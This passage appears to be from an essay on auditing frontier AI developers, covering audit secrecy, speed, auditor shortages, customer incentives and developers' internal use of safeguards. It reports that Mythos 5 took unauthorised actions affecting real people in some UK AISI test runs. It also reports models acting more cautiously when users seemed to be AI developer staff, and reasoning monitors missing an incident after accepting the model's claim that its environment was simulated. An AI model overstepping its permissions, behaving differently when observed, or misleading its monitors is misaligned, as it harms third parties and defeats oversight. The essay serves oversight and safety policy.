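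Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while company policies and the two state laws only partly cover the first two. But for a model that stays in-house, California's law is probably more useful because it specifically mentions internal use.

Customers could rely on these disclosures for some purposes, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A large customer could also write the policy into its contract, with a right to end the contract if the developer breaks the policy.

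However, the laws mostly leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the public versions omit details an expert would need in order to disagree. Anthropic says it redacts text that would help people misuse its models or reveal commercially sensitive information. It asks its reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate, which helps, but customers still have to trust the reviewers.

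### Objections to auditing

#### Secrecy

Developers don't want outsiders to reveal their methods. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* cites a Reuters report that both companies tried to control what independent evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information.

In September Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive passages, but not simply because they were unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that if a company can redact the findings, "you've already lost the game in terms of safety".

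Giving customers the full audit report seems to go too far, since a report that explains how to get past a developer's security would make theft easier. Customers only need to know whether the security is adequate, not how it works. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. They also want independent arbitration over redactions. Without it, a developer could hide an embarrassing finding by claiming it was a trade secret.

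#### Speed

Some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change their models and safeguards. A yearly check may be enough for things that change slowly, such as who is allowed to overrule the safety staff. Brundage and colleagues would combine yearly checks with automatic monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

Evaluators who work inside the company could also keep up with its work better than visitors, but they might become too friendly with the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moving evaluators between companies might reduce this risk, as might paying them from outside, which the auditing proposal requires at AAL-3. A group of large customers could fund and choose the auditor, as an oil company does when it appoints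 a tanker inspector.

#### Too few good auditors

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Few people have that expertise, and many who have it own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting specialist firms work under a lead auditor. California has passed laws to register auditors and develop standards for them, but building a profession will take time.

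Inexperienced testers could also do harm. July's break-ins happened in an outside firm's test environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of its 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

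Even a skilled auditor may not see a model's usual behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models behaved differently depending on who the user seemed to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI developer. An auditor can still check whether the doors are locked and the logs are complete, because those checks don't depend on how the model behaves.

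#### Indifferent customers

The hardest objection to answer is that customers won't ask, because most of the damage would fall on others. Legal requirements could make asking much easier. Once Illinois has required a developer to get an audit, a customer such as a bank only has to ask for the results and decide what to do if they are bad. OpenAI has also endorsed a measure that would make independent audits compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

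### When developers use their own products

Customers may also affect internal use without meaning to, because developers use many of the tools they sell. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a mode in which the agent works with little supervision while a filter blocks dangerous actions. Customers want such a filter because an agent might delete their files. Anthropic uses the same kind of filter on some of its most autonomous internal agents.

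Anthropic's tests suggest that this filter would have stopped two of the three incidents it reported in July. The hacking safeguards in Claude Fable 5, a model on general sale, would have stopped all three. But neither was running, because developers remove safeguards to test how well a model can hack. Customers' safeguards therefore often don't cover the most dangerous in-house work.

Some monitoring tools can also miss the incidents they are meant to catch. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated.

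Customers also want things that can compete with in-house safety, such as new features. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Customers gained some security but had to wait for features. A developer short of revenue might be less willing to make them wait.

Developers can also pressure their own suppliers. After July's incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It now asks every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to seal off the test environment by default, check it before each evaluation, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor the model as it works. This is close to a customer-driven safety norm, with Anthropic in the customer's position. Anthropic had taken the blame for another firm's mistake, and it could withhold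 the models until the testers agreed.
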